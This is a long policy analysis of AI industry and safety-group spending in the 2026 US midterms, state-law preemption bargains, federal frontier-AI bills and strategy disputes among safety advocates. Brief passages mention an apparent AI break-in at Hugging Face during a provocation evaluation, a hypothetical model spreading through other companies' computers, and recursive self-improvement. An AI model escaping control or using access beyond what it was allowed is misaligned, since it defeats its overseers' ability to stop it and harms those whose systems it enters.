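In Utah's newly drawn 3rd District, Public First's network spent more than $950,000 on Maloy's primary against Phil Lyman, a former state representative. The network called her "someone who's worked the issue", and she has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. But the main local dispute about AI was over a proposed data center in Box Elder County, which both candidates wanted to be more transparent. Lyman suspected that the network backed Maloy because Public First's co-founder, Stewart, had held her seat before her.

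Maloy won, but she was already in Congress and could quote Trump in her favour, so she might well have won without the money. By the time CNBC reported on the networks' records, every candidate Public First Action had backed except Bores had won a primary.

Aaron Flint ran with the same backing in both the Republican primary and the general election in Montana's 1st District, which makes the two results useful to compare. American Mission helped him in the primary, where his opponent Al Olszewski lost by 30 points after $877,000 in advertising for Flint. Trump had also endorsed Flint, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. In November Flint lost to his Democratic opponent. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC critical of the AI industry, had spent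 more than $1 million against him. Republicans were also losing across the country, so the result can't be attributed to either side's spending alone.

North Carolina offers better evidence that AI money can influence elections. Jobs and Democracy spent more than $1.6 million late in the primary to help the Democratic congresswoman Valerie Foushee, who beat Nida Allam, a progressive county commissioner, by a margin narrow enough that the spending could plausibly have changed the result. The advertisements presented Foushee as an opponent of Trump and ICE. Allam wanted a moratorium on data centers, so money from the safety side helped defeat a candidate who wanted to restrain the industry in another way. The Nation (2026) complained that Foushee, who sits on a Democratic commission on AI, had taken help from the lobby she was supposed to regulate.

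### What the winners owe

In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, as did 10 of Public First's 17. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it often backed favourites in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general elections. In South Carolina, American Mission and a related super PAC spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

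Two of Public First's winning candidates, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, will bring unusual expertise to the House. Wiener wrote California's AI safety legislation, and Rutinel helped write Colorado's. Rutinel made his record on AI central to his campaign, so his victory is better evidence of support for regulation than Maloy's.

Candidates may still vote against the policies of groups that spent money to support them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. According to Arizona Capitol Times (2026), Public First had also run advertisements for him. In Texas, Defending Our Values spent about $234,000 on the Republican Alex Mealer, who wanted uniform national rules and promised to help pass Trump's AI framework, which would override state laws that Public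 First Action wants to protect.

Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas, thinks the groups mostly "elect kindred spirits" and do not try to change anyone's mind. If so, the money matters most in open primaries, where it can help the more sympathetic candidate win.

### Why the cryptocurrency method may not work for AI

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars opposing the industry's critics and supporting its allies in both parties, mostly with advertisements about subjects other than cryptocurrency. Politicians who had seen a colleague lose then had a reason to leave the industry alone.

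Leicht argued before the midterms that this method depends on the issue mattering little to voters. Few voters cared about cryptocurrency, so a politician gave up almost nothing by doing what Fairshake wanted. Voters do care about AI's effects, so a politician who backs the industry to avoid hostile advertisements may lose more votes than the advertisements would have taken away. Leicht also expected that targeted candidates could gain by presenting themselves as victims of Big Tech, and that other donors would pay to defend them.

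Much of this happened. Public First outspent the industry on Bores's behalf, and Leading the Future became far more cautious in the general election. In Ohio, Republicans' Senate campaign committee called data centers a "sleeper issue for the entire election cycle", according to a memo reported by MPR News (2026). The committee warned the industry that politicians everywhere would become wary of data centers if Senator Jon Husted lost. Husted, who had promoted data centers as lieutenant governor, lost to Sherrod Brown. Brown had lost his Senate seat in 2024 after the cryptocurrency industry spent heavily against him.

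The election is still an imperfect test of Leicht's theory. Democrats took nine Senate seats from Republicans, according to The National Memo's *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke*, which means many Republicans would have lost whatever they thought about AI. The cryptocurrency industry also did badly, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, so low salience did not protect it this time. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers crucial or a major factor in their choice, but people often agree that a subject matters when a pollster names it.

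The method can also succeed without winning elections. Bores lost, and other state legislators may now hesitate to sponsor a bill like his. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told The Texas Tribune that policymakers "may be afraid of making them angry". This effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the bills that legislators decide not to write. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the industry needs only enough allies to block it. Leicht's claim is more convincing for general elections and for subjects voters can see, such as data centers, than for low-turnout primaries or technical clauses about testing frontier models.

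### Anonymous donors and Anthropic's money

Public First Action wants AI companies to be more open, but it hides most of its own donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* called this ironic. The article noted that Anthropic had barred the group from using its $20 million donation to influence federal elections. At least $5.5 million that the group sent to its super PACs must have come from other, undisclosed donors.

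The same calculation now gives a much larger sum. By Koltai's figures, Public First Action sent $24.3 million to its three super PACs, and Anthropic put the same restriction on its second gift. The restriction keeps Anthropic's money out of campaigns, but it also means that unnamed donors paid for most of the campaigning.

Public First Action told Transformer that its policy is not to comment on donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who openly gave $500,000, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard" and that he wanted to counter the industry's spending. Transformer accepted that many Washington groups do this, and that secrecy about a dangerous AI model could do far more harm than secrecy about a donation. But it found that Leading the Future, which Public First Action accuses of hiding its aims, disclosed more about who paid for its campaigns. The comparison is damaging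 because people are likely to expect openness from advocates who ask companies to accept outside scrutiny.

Anthropic's restriction only partly protects Public First Action's independence, because if the company pays for staff, polling and issue advertising, the group can spend more of other donors' money on elections. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI and would itself have to follow the rules the group wants. That those rules could cost Anthropic money is some evidence of sincerity, but it does not rule out the cartel motive that Steve Bannon and Chip Roy suspect.

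Many critics ignore the restriction. The Nation calls Jobs and Democracy "Anthropic's super PAC", and Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic's donations among more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors. A candidate who relied on Public First could hardly take the original Humans First pledge to refuse AI companies' money.

Guardrails Alliance has tried to avoid this problem by raising money from union members, technology workers and AI safety researchers. It had about $400,000 in the bank in July, when Leading the Future had $31 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Guardrails Alliance later helped Angela Gonzalez-Torres unseat Jimmy Gomez, a California congressman.

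The Democratic Party has since made such help riskier. In November the Democratic National Committee presented a rule for the 2028 presidential primary. To join official debates, candidates must promise to denounce super PAC and 501(c)(4) advertisements for or against primary candidates when the committee tells them to. A Democrat who campaigns on AI safety could therefore have to denounce an advertisement praising that position.

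## The proposal to give up state laws for federal safety rules

A year before the midterms, the former White House adviser Dean Ball and the policy writer Anton Leicht proposed a bargain that might have made much of this spending unnecessary. Safety advocates would accept federal preemption of some state AI laws, and in return the tech right would accept federal safety rules for frontier models. Congress has not passed the bargain, but the main House proposal of 2026 began as a version of it.

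### What each side would give up

In *Be It Enacted*, an article in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball published a draft law that relied on disclosure. Companies that spend heavily on AI research would have to publish how they test for and reduce severe risks. Companies whose language models have many monthly users would have to publish how they want the models to behave, including with children. Ball chose two thresholds because some companies spend heavily on research but have few users, while others have many users but spend less on research. Safe Superintelligence has no users because it plans to release nothing until it has built superintelligence, but its research spending means it would have to explain its approach to safety. A popular companion chatbot company might only have to publish the document on behaviour.

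In return, states could not enact laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. These limits would expire after three years, but the disclosure duties would be permanent. General laws on privacy, civil rights and consumer protection would still apply to AI, as would the common law, the judge-made rules under which injured people can sue.

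Leicht endorsed the idea a week later in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* but thought Ball had offered too little. Ball's safety rules largely repeated SB 53, a law California had just passed, and safety groups would not risk their alliances for something they already had. Leicht suggested adding at least light testing of models before release. He also asked safety advocates to leave other causes out of the bill, so that the federal rules would be strict but narrow while preemption covered more than frontier safety. He proposed that the two camps negotiate privately at first, because safety groups in particular would lose allies if the talks became public and then failed.

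### Why Leicht expected both camps to lose

A week after that, Leicht defended the deal with an argument about the tech right's future:

1. The tech right brings the president few voters, so it loses influence as the public comes to care about AI.
2. By 2028 the tech right could be a burden to the party. Democrats, or a Republican rival, would accuse the party's candidate of selling out workers to technology billionaires.
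3. Populists would probably replace it. Technocrats could take over only while the public paid little attention, and in those conditions the tech right is too strong to remove.
4. Populists would make worse policy. They would restrict AI exports to friendly countries, slow American companies' use of AI and understand less about the technology in an emergency.
5. Safety advocates would gain little from the change, because politicians can answer worries about jobs and children without regulating frontier models.
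6. Both camps should therefore settle while they still have influence.

Leicht also saw a tactical benefit in the tech right keeping its influence. As long as it quarrels with populists in Congress, outsiders can side with one camp to stop the other. A populist White House, by contrast, would agree with most congressional Republicans and could ignore everyone else.

The argument is strongest on how the tech right loses influence, which the data center fights and the midterms have since supported. It is weaker on what populists would do with power. Leicht called frontier safety the "trickiest" part of his case, because anyone who thinks slower deployment makes AI safer might welcome the delays he expects from populists.

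### Reasons to refuse the deal

Populists have already proposed stricter safety rules than either Ball or Leicht has. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill from Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. Developers would have to submit any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to the Department of Energy for testing before releasing it. The department could demand the code, the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). Companies that refused would face steep daily fines.

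Leicht replied that senators can easily promote bills that are unlikely to pass, and might behave differently if they had to govern. The warning is fair, but it applies equally to promises from the tech right. By July 2026, Leicht was calling the administration's AI policy "erratic" in *The Flood*, describing a mixture of licensing by executive order and almost no rules. David Sacks had left his White House post by then, so the tech right was not solely to blame, but its knowledge of the technology had not produced steady policy.

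Safety advocates also had reason to doubt that the administration would offer a real exchange. According to Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again*, the White House's March 2026 framework contained no national policy on frontier risks. The framework also advised Congress against creating a new AI agency or allowing stronger state rules. In *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz refused to support even a strong version of it, because it would override the California and New York laws and replace them with "essentially nothing". He was responding to the White House, not to Ball or Leicht, but the White House would have to sign and carry out any deal they made.

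The timing of the exchange adds to the distrust, because companies could use preemption in court as soon as the president signed the bill, while federal testing would still need standards, staff and money. An administration that disliked the safety rules could delay them, and safety advocates would have nothing left to bargain with. Ball's three-year limit reduces this danger, but it would be safer to suspend state laws only after federal testing had begun. The 203 state lawmakers who opposed a similar freeze in June 2026 warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast.

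The state laws also have value. The Economist article in the Hindustan Times reports that California requires AI companies to report safety incidents within 15 days, with penalties of up to $1 million, and that New York requires faster reports and sets larger fines. But California's law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened during an evaluation designed to provoke bad behaviour. A federal law could close that gap, but California's legislature could also close it if Congress had not barred it from doing so.

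Vice President Vance had argued for preemption as a way to stop "progressive" states from controlling AI's future. In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Schneier (2025) took this as a sign of growing polarisation, but he thought Republicans had as much reason as Democrats to want state protection from Big Tech. On this view, safety advocates who agreed to give up state laws would also lose one of the few positions on which the two parties' state legislators agree.

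### Why blocking a bill is easier than passing one

Each group in the 2025 alliance had its own reason to oppose the moratorium, which threatened the law that group most favoured. To pass a bill together, the groups would all have to prefer the same text to no bill, and ideally to any bill they could get without the others. Leicht points out that a union worried about jobs has little reason to support a bill on frontier risks when Congress could pass one that deals only with jobs.

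Safety advocates sometimes hope to add their own clauses to popular bills, such as more money for government testing in a child-safety law. Leicht expects sponsors to cut these clauses in the last days of negotiation, when they need industry's consent or one more vote. Even if a super PAC can't stop a popular bill, it can attack a single clause that few voters would miss.

In June 2026 administration officials explored a trade that would have left out AI safety advocates. Loesel (2026), in *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, reports that they held meetings to gauge support for children's online safety and digital likeness rules in exchange for preemption of some state AI laws. Senator Blackburn had nearly accepted a moratorium the year before in a deal on the same subjects. This time free-market groups objected. Adam Thierer, who had first suggested the moratorium, co-wrote R Street Institute's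 *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026), which urged companies to reject the trade.

The Great American AI Act, released the same month, came closest to what Ball and Leicht had wanted. Three Democrats and three Republicans presented the 269-page draft, according to Mollenkamp. It would have turned the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law and strengthened the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, in exchange for the three-year freeze on state laws. Arnold and Bullock considered it the best federal framework anyone had introduced. They still opposed passing it as written because they wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

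Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) ran advertisements against Lori Trahan, the draft's lead Democrat. Leicht writes that the advertisements left out what the draft would do for safety and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. He admits that the bill would probably have failed anyway, but he worries that politicians who care about frontier safety but disagree with unions or child-safety groups will now expect to be attacked for suggesting a compromise.

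Leicht blames the alliance of 2025, in which ARI and similar groups joined forces with unions, child-safety campaigners and populists. Most of these allies "would never go for" a trade of preemption of state laws for narrow safety rules, so the safety groups risked acting like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat". Leicht wants donors to fund many separate safety organisations, so that a defence hawk, a pro-technology moderate and a left populist can each support the same safety clauses for their own reasons. He takes seriously the answer from some of his opponents that Democrats will write any technology regulation, and that no Democrat can build a majority against labour and child-safety groups.

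ARI had its own reasons for rejecting the draft. Its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* lists minimum conditions for any federal law, including that developers must not set safety standards alone. ARI's refusal seems to have improved the offer, or at least did not worsen it. Trahan and Jay Obernolte narrowed the preemption in the FRONTIER Act, and Trahan later proposed letting stricter state laws survive. Leicht had noted in *The Night Before Preemption* that safety advocates believed time was on their side. They have been right so far about the terms of the deal, but they still have no federal law, and companies have trained much stronger models in the meantime.

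Leicht had also doubted that alarming incidents would make frontier safety a political priority. But after the Hugging Face break-in, members of both parties announced bills that directly addressed losing control of AI. He underestimated how much one accident could influence politicians, though those bills have not passed either.

### The votes a federal law needs

Republicans hold 53 Senate seats until January 3, 2027, and need seven Democrats to reach the 60 votes usually needed to pass a bill. Democrats will then hold 56 seats and need four Republicans, plus one more for each Democrat who won't support it.

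Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. With 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) reports that Trump said before the election he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, though he later said he might cooperate on healthcare.

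In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, an episode of a podcast about reducing severe risks, Wiblin says 60 Senate votes are probably within reach. He names Hawley, Blackburn and John Kennedy of Louisiana as Republican senators who have led the push to act. With their support, Democrats would still be one vote short. But Hawley and Blackburn care about more than frontier models, so a bill limited to those models could lose their votes.

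| Subject left out | Who might withdraw support | Who might find the bill easier to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Parents' groups, child-safety campaigners, Blackburn | Free-market conservatives who think such rules violate free speech |
| New liability for developers | Ro Khanna, a California Democrat; Hawley and Dick Durbin, who sponsor a liability bill | AI companies and their investors |
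| Jobs | The AFL-CIO, Bernie Sanders, Hawley | Republicans who oppose new rules for employers |

The table relies on what these people have called for, since nobody has asked them to vote on such a bill. For example, The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reported that Khanna called liability and criminal penalties his "third and most important" demand.

Democrats have two plausible ways to reach 60 Senate votes. They could write a broad bill and recruit populist Republicans, or write a narrow one with Republican leaders such as John Thune and Ted Cruz. The broad bill fits the alliance that safety groups have built, but it would be more likely to be vetoed. The narrow one might get Trump's signature but lose support from unions and parents. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026)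 argues that the threat of a veto leaves room only for light regulation.

Brad Carson has suggested two compromises, one on a bill's scope and the other on how easily the government could shut down a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development, while the Senate bill from Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar was expected to make officials ask a court first. A judge could stop an administration from punishing a company it dislikes, which is a real worry after the disputes between Trump and Anthropic. But going to court takes time, and officials might have only hours to stop a model that was spreading through other companies' computers.

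### Amodei's legislative outline

On November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for federal law. His plan relies on experts, tests and licensed inspectors:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the danger before they train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they sell it, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing.** Government agencies or organisations they license test each model for risks such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government can block a release, and can also block training or internal use.
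3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside inspectors work within each company, with roughly the access that employees have.
4. **A speed limit.** Companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
5. **Pacing.** Companies cannot go past certain levels of capability until their safeguards have improved enough.

The speed limit addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. If each model speeds up work on the next, progress could become too fast for anyone to check. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow at most four such steps a year and a 60-day wait six. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out voluntarily would allow 26. However, the rule applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid the wait by advancing in small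 steps. Its previous model could also keep working on research during the wait.

Amodei would let the government stop companies, while Ball would make them explain their safety measures. Amodei also doesn't ask the states to give up anything. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, says he wants federal law to set minimum requirements and let states go further. Companies that followed the new rules would still be liable for harm they caused. Anthropic had been more open to a trade earlier in the year, when its *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepted "surgical" preemption if Congress passed a law at least as strong as the company's own framework.

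Without preemption, Amodei's plan gives the tech right little reason to agree. The populist left thinks the plan is too weak because Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, answered, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

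### Regulatory capture or a cartel

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which happens when an industry gains so much influence over its rules or its regulator that they serve leading companies instead of the public. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a copy of an Axios article, quotes his reasoning that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and small companies cannot. If an audit cost $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a startup with $20 million in revenue would spend half.

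Bannon told the Pro-Human Assembly in September that AI companies were using a crisis to create "a moat, a cartel", Scripps News reported. A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit competition among themselves. It needs no regulator, and it harms customers even if no startup wants to enter the market. The cartel charge fits a shared slowdown better than audits. Companies would probably need an exemption from competition law to coordinate a pause, according to the Economist article in the Hindustan Times.

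Sacks and Bannon draw nearly opposite conclusions. Sacks prefers product liability to government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability costs a careful startup little, but courts act only after someone is hurt, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Bannon wants the government to impose controls without letting the companies write them.

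Rules that burden small developers without a safety reason would be evidence of capture. The current proposals offer Sacks little such evidence. Amodei's plan covers frontier models, and the FRONTIER Act covers only developers of very large models, with duties that depend on a company's revenue and resources. Sacks says the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use, but this matters only if Congress extends the rules to those models. Congress could do so, because safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

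Another sign would be companies choosing their own evaluators. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative commentary, repeats the accusation that people close to Anthropic control the evaluators. The accusation overstates a real problem. Government licensing of evaluators would help only if they also had no financial ties to the companies and could not lose their jobs for reporting unfavourable results.

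Companies might also offer weak rules in exchange for protection from stronger ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found something like this in an OpenAI proposal, which specified preemption much more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors its safety rules would need. Amodei's outline fits this pattern badly, because it keeps state laws and liability and would let officials stop Anthropic's own training. But a waiting period that slowed every company equally would help whichever was already ahead. The best test will be what Anthropic's lobbyists ask for once Congress starts writing the details.

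### Federal bills in December 2026

Congress had not passed any of the main frontier-safety proposals by early December. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes most of them.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main requirement | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Licensed organisations assess developers; the commerce secretary can suspend development in an emergency | Introduced in July; Trahan proposed changes on November 19 |
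| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Developers keep the ability to shut down advanced systems | Introduced in July |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (D), Mike Lawler (R) | A federal standards agency writes guidance on finding and controlling AI agents | Announced in September |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | The Department of Energy tests frontier models before release | Unveiled, not passed |
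| Senate AI safety bill | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | The government can ask a court to block a release | Under negotiation in September |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence | Unveiled in September |

Senator Maria Cantwell added her own framework in October. Londono insisted in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that any such law must override state rules, the demand that divided Congress in 2025. These bills will lapse on January 3 unless Congress passes them first. A spokesperson for Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said in November that AI would be "a top priority" for the new majority, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

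Some measures might win enough Republican votes to override a veto. Wiblin expects broad support for requiring companies to protect their models from Chinese theft and for tighter chip export controls. He is less sure about incident reporting, kill switches and whistleblower protections. He also suggests putting money for CAISI into a bill that Trump would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill.

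## The dispute among safety advocates over mass politics and expert credibility

Safety advocates cannot pass any of these bills on their own, and they disagree about whose help to seek. Some want to keep working through experts and officials. Others want to build a mass movement, recruit conservative allies, or tell politicians plainly that AI could kill everyone. Many fear that the wrong choice would make AI researchers, company staff and officials lose respect for the field. They usually assert this loss of credibility without trying to measure it.

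### From specialists to parties

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described two conditions an issue can be in. In a closed policy subsystem, a few agencies, committees and interest groups manage the issue and define it in technical terms. Few voters notice, and policy changes in small steps. In the macropolitical arena, party leaders and the national press take up the issue, the argument becomes ideological, and policy can change suddenly. A disaster, a new moral story in the press or a social movement can push an issue out of a subsystem and into the macropolitical arena.

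Gun control illustrates the change. Officials once treated it mainly as crime prevention and public safety. At a 1977 convention in Cincinnati, members of the National Rifle Association shifted the organisation's focus from hunting, conservation and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms. Guns then became part of party identity, and state laws diverged. Some states let people carry a gun without a permit, while others passed red-flag laws, which let courts take guns from people they consider dangerous. The history doesn't fit the model neatly, since Congress had already fought over guns in the 1960s. Even now, many people in both parties support some restrictions, such as keeping guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders.

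The model is awkward for safety advocates because specialists lose control of an issue just when large changes become possible. Advocates who would be satisfied with testing and disclosure rules have good reason to leave AI to specialists, but those who want a halt to superintelligence need a sudden change, which specialists rarely produce. By the autumn of 2026, advocates only partly controlled this choice. Within a few months there had been an alarming accident, a wave of protests and a president who called the danger a hoax.

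### Four strategies

Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that the AI safety field had two assets, public support that nobody had manufactured and high credibility among experts, and that a popular movement would endanger both.

Leicht also doubted that a movement could ask for the right things. A movement needs a demand that stays the same for years, but the best safety policy changes with the technology. If campaigners had organised around a limit of 10^25 computing operations for training a model, he wrote, their demand would already be unworkable. Supporters cannot easily tell a sensible change of course from a betrayal, because nobody can count how much a law has reduced the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners could switch from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. Leicht expected an AI safety movement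 to drift towards more popular grievances. He preferred narrow organisations that represent a real constituency, citing Encode's work with young people.

The essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* accepts that asking governments to regulate computing power or sign treaties is political, but it objects to any politics beyond that. Suppose an astronomer finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035, and keeps posting about zoning reform between television interviews. People would start to doubt her warning. In the same way, a safety researcher's opinions on immigration or the Middle East reduce the whole field's credibility. The essay recommends that safety organisations take no position on other subjects and cultivate champions in both parties.

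Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, was more concerned with whom the field attracts. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he described two possible futures for AI safety. In one, it becomes the community that knows the most about advanced models, and talented young researchers keep joining because it is the best place to discuss them. In the other, it comes to resemble environmentalism, with a broader reach but fewer of the most competent people.

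The case for a mass movement begins with the claim that experts have too little political power on their own. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, quotes Alex McCoy, who then led the progressive half of Humans First. He argued that the AI safety field could never match the industry's money unless it joined constituencies with power of their own. He said that concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers would bring hundreds of people to a protest, while rich technologists' talk of extinction would not. He saw the unaccountable power of AI investors and executives as the common cause of these concerns. He also thought Congress would legislate on AI regardless, and would leave out the field's concerns if the field stayed out of politics.

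John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, cares most about human extinction but thinks "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains people to make videos about AI safety, is also concerned that the field leaves people out, and he doubts that a small, uniform group can design protections for people it does not include.

Geoffrey Miller's speech to the national conservatives is the best-known attempt to court the right in its own language. *Making a conservative case for alignment* instead presents safety research as a national security project, and reports that lawmakers were receptive to a public and private effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. *Applying right-wing frames to AGI (geo)politics* compares the human economy to a small country facing incursions by AI-controlled currencies, products and companies. It argues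 that countries that want to stay in charge should therefore refuse to let AI systems operate from places with lax rules. Neither argument requires a writer to claim a faith he does not have, which is what readers on the EA Forum objected to in Miller's case.

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's campaign to brief politicians, thinks all this strategy is unnecessary. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, he writes that most politicians have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. He says advocates have to get their attention, inform them and give them something to do. He considers persuasion the easiest step, because people already want to stay alive. Experts had warned him that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction, but in little more than a year ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 backed its campaign.

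A reader counted only 35 members of the 650-seat House of Commons among the 112 signatories. The reader looked up five of them and found that only one had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Alfour replied that he was answering the experts who had said the subject was off limits. The signatures do refute that claim, but they don't show that his method works better than the technical and policy work he criticises, although the British bill that ControlAI drafted seven months later strengthens his case. ControlAI also briefs politicians in person, so its success doesn't contradict the message tests in which extinction warnings did poorly with the public.

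### Saying what one does not believe

An advocate who leads with jobs or data centers because they are popular may make claims she privately doubts. Researchers can check many of these claims, and once they catch her exaggerating for effect, they cannot tell which of her other warnings she believes. Leicht warned in 2025 in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, that such transparent opportunism could hurt AI policy with both parties.

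ControlAI's campaign against deepfakes, which came before its campaign on extinction, provides some direct evidence. In the comments on Alfour's essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the deepfake campaign misleading and its statistics cherry-picked. He guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith, using the issue to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading and said its report contained the full argument. Another critic was glad that the group had moved on.

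Nobody proved bad faith, but the suspicion lost ControlAI some trust with Habryka, who takes the risk of extinction seriously and should have been a natural ally. This evidence is limited because it comes from a few people who read and argue about AI safety. Machine-learning researchers who never visit these forums may not notice or care. The same limit applies to Miller's exchange with effective altruists and to the complaint about false claims on data center water use that Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, made to Transformer.

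Advocates lose credibility when they pretend about their motives, but they can campaign on everyday harms without doing so. McCoy seems to believe that concentrated power is the underlying problem, so he loses no credibility by talking about jobs. Sherman's indirect approach is riskier, but he is open about where it leads.

### Becoming one party's cause

Climate change is the example that worries advocates most. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that climate campaigners' universal message about children, the planet and polar bears did not keep the issue from becoming partisan. In its account, fossil fuel companies spent decades presenting climate action as a left-wing cause. The proposed remedies, such as regulation and international agreements, already appealed to the left, and many activists also took up the left's other causes. The essay concludes that an issue stays bipartisan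 only if people keep working at it, because opponents will keep trying to make it partisan.

One reader drew the opposite lesson, that safety advocates should have joined the left years ago, because its distrust of commercial motives would have kept idealistic engineers from working for AI companies. The essayist replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam that doesn't work, which makes it a strange partner for people who think AI could transform the world. Another reader predicted a split between nationalists and internationalists instead of left and right. Steve Bannon's call to quarantine China and Bernie Sanders's call for a treaty fit that prediction well.

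If AI safety became one party's cause, officials in the other party would find it politically harder to listen to safety experts. Lori Trahan's account of her Republican colleagues after Trump's "hoax" posts is direct evidence of this, but Trump caused that difficulty by attacking the issue. Company staff might also keep quiet if their employers needed contracts from a hostile administration. Researchers who vote for the other party might start to read safety papers as political documents, though no survey has tested whether they do.

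Safety advocates can acquire a partisan reputation without joining an alliance. In *Geoffrey Miller's quick takes*, an effective altruist wrote that Trump's movement sees the poor people who receive charity bed nets as subhuman, and expected nothing from it but "pure disdain". Miller called this "outrageously partisan" and said such attitudes had alienated many conservatives. Effective altruists leaned left long before anyone organised a populist campaign about AI, so staying out of mass politics would leave their partisan reputation unchanged. A conservative reader of Transformer argued that a purely left-wing movement would not move a right-wing administration.

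### Being judged by one's allies

Most people know little about AI safety, so Leicht expects them to judge it by whatever they see, such as a disruptive protest or the arrest of a donor. Research on "radical flanks" suggests that militant activists can help moderates as long as the public sees the two as separate groups. Leicht thinks the public would not see them as separate, because the same donors would probably fund both.

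Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that a radical flank can help or hurt a movement. She cited Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, as a helpful one. The public disliked the tactic, but Social Change Lab concluded from its research that the protests drew attention to home insulation, after which more moderate groups won policy changes.

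Leicht predicted that if safety donors incubated a movement, opponents would call it astroturf and then dismiss genuine public concern along with it. The Dossier did call Humans First a fake grassroots movement within weeks of its launch, but the accusation had less effect than he predicted. Voters in November approved nearly all the local measures against data centers, and politicians readily recognized that the opposition was real.

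There is also some evidence about officials, but it concerns donors more than populists. In the same essay, published six months before Humans First appeared, Leicht reported that senior administration officials were watching where safety money went and readily dismissed advice they could link to the main funders. Avoiding protests would not have solved this problem for advocates.

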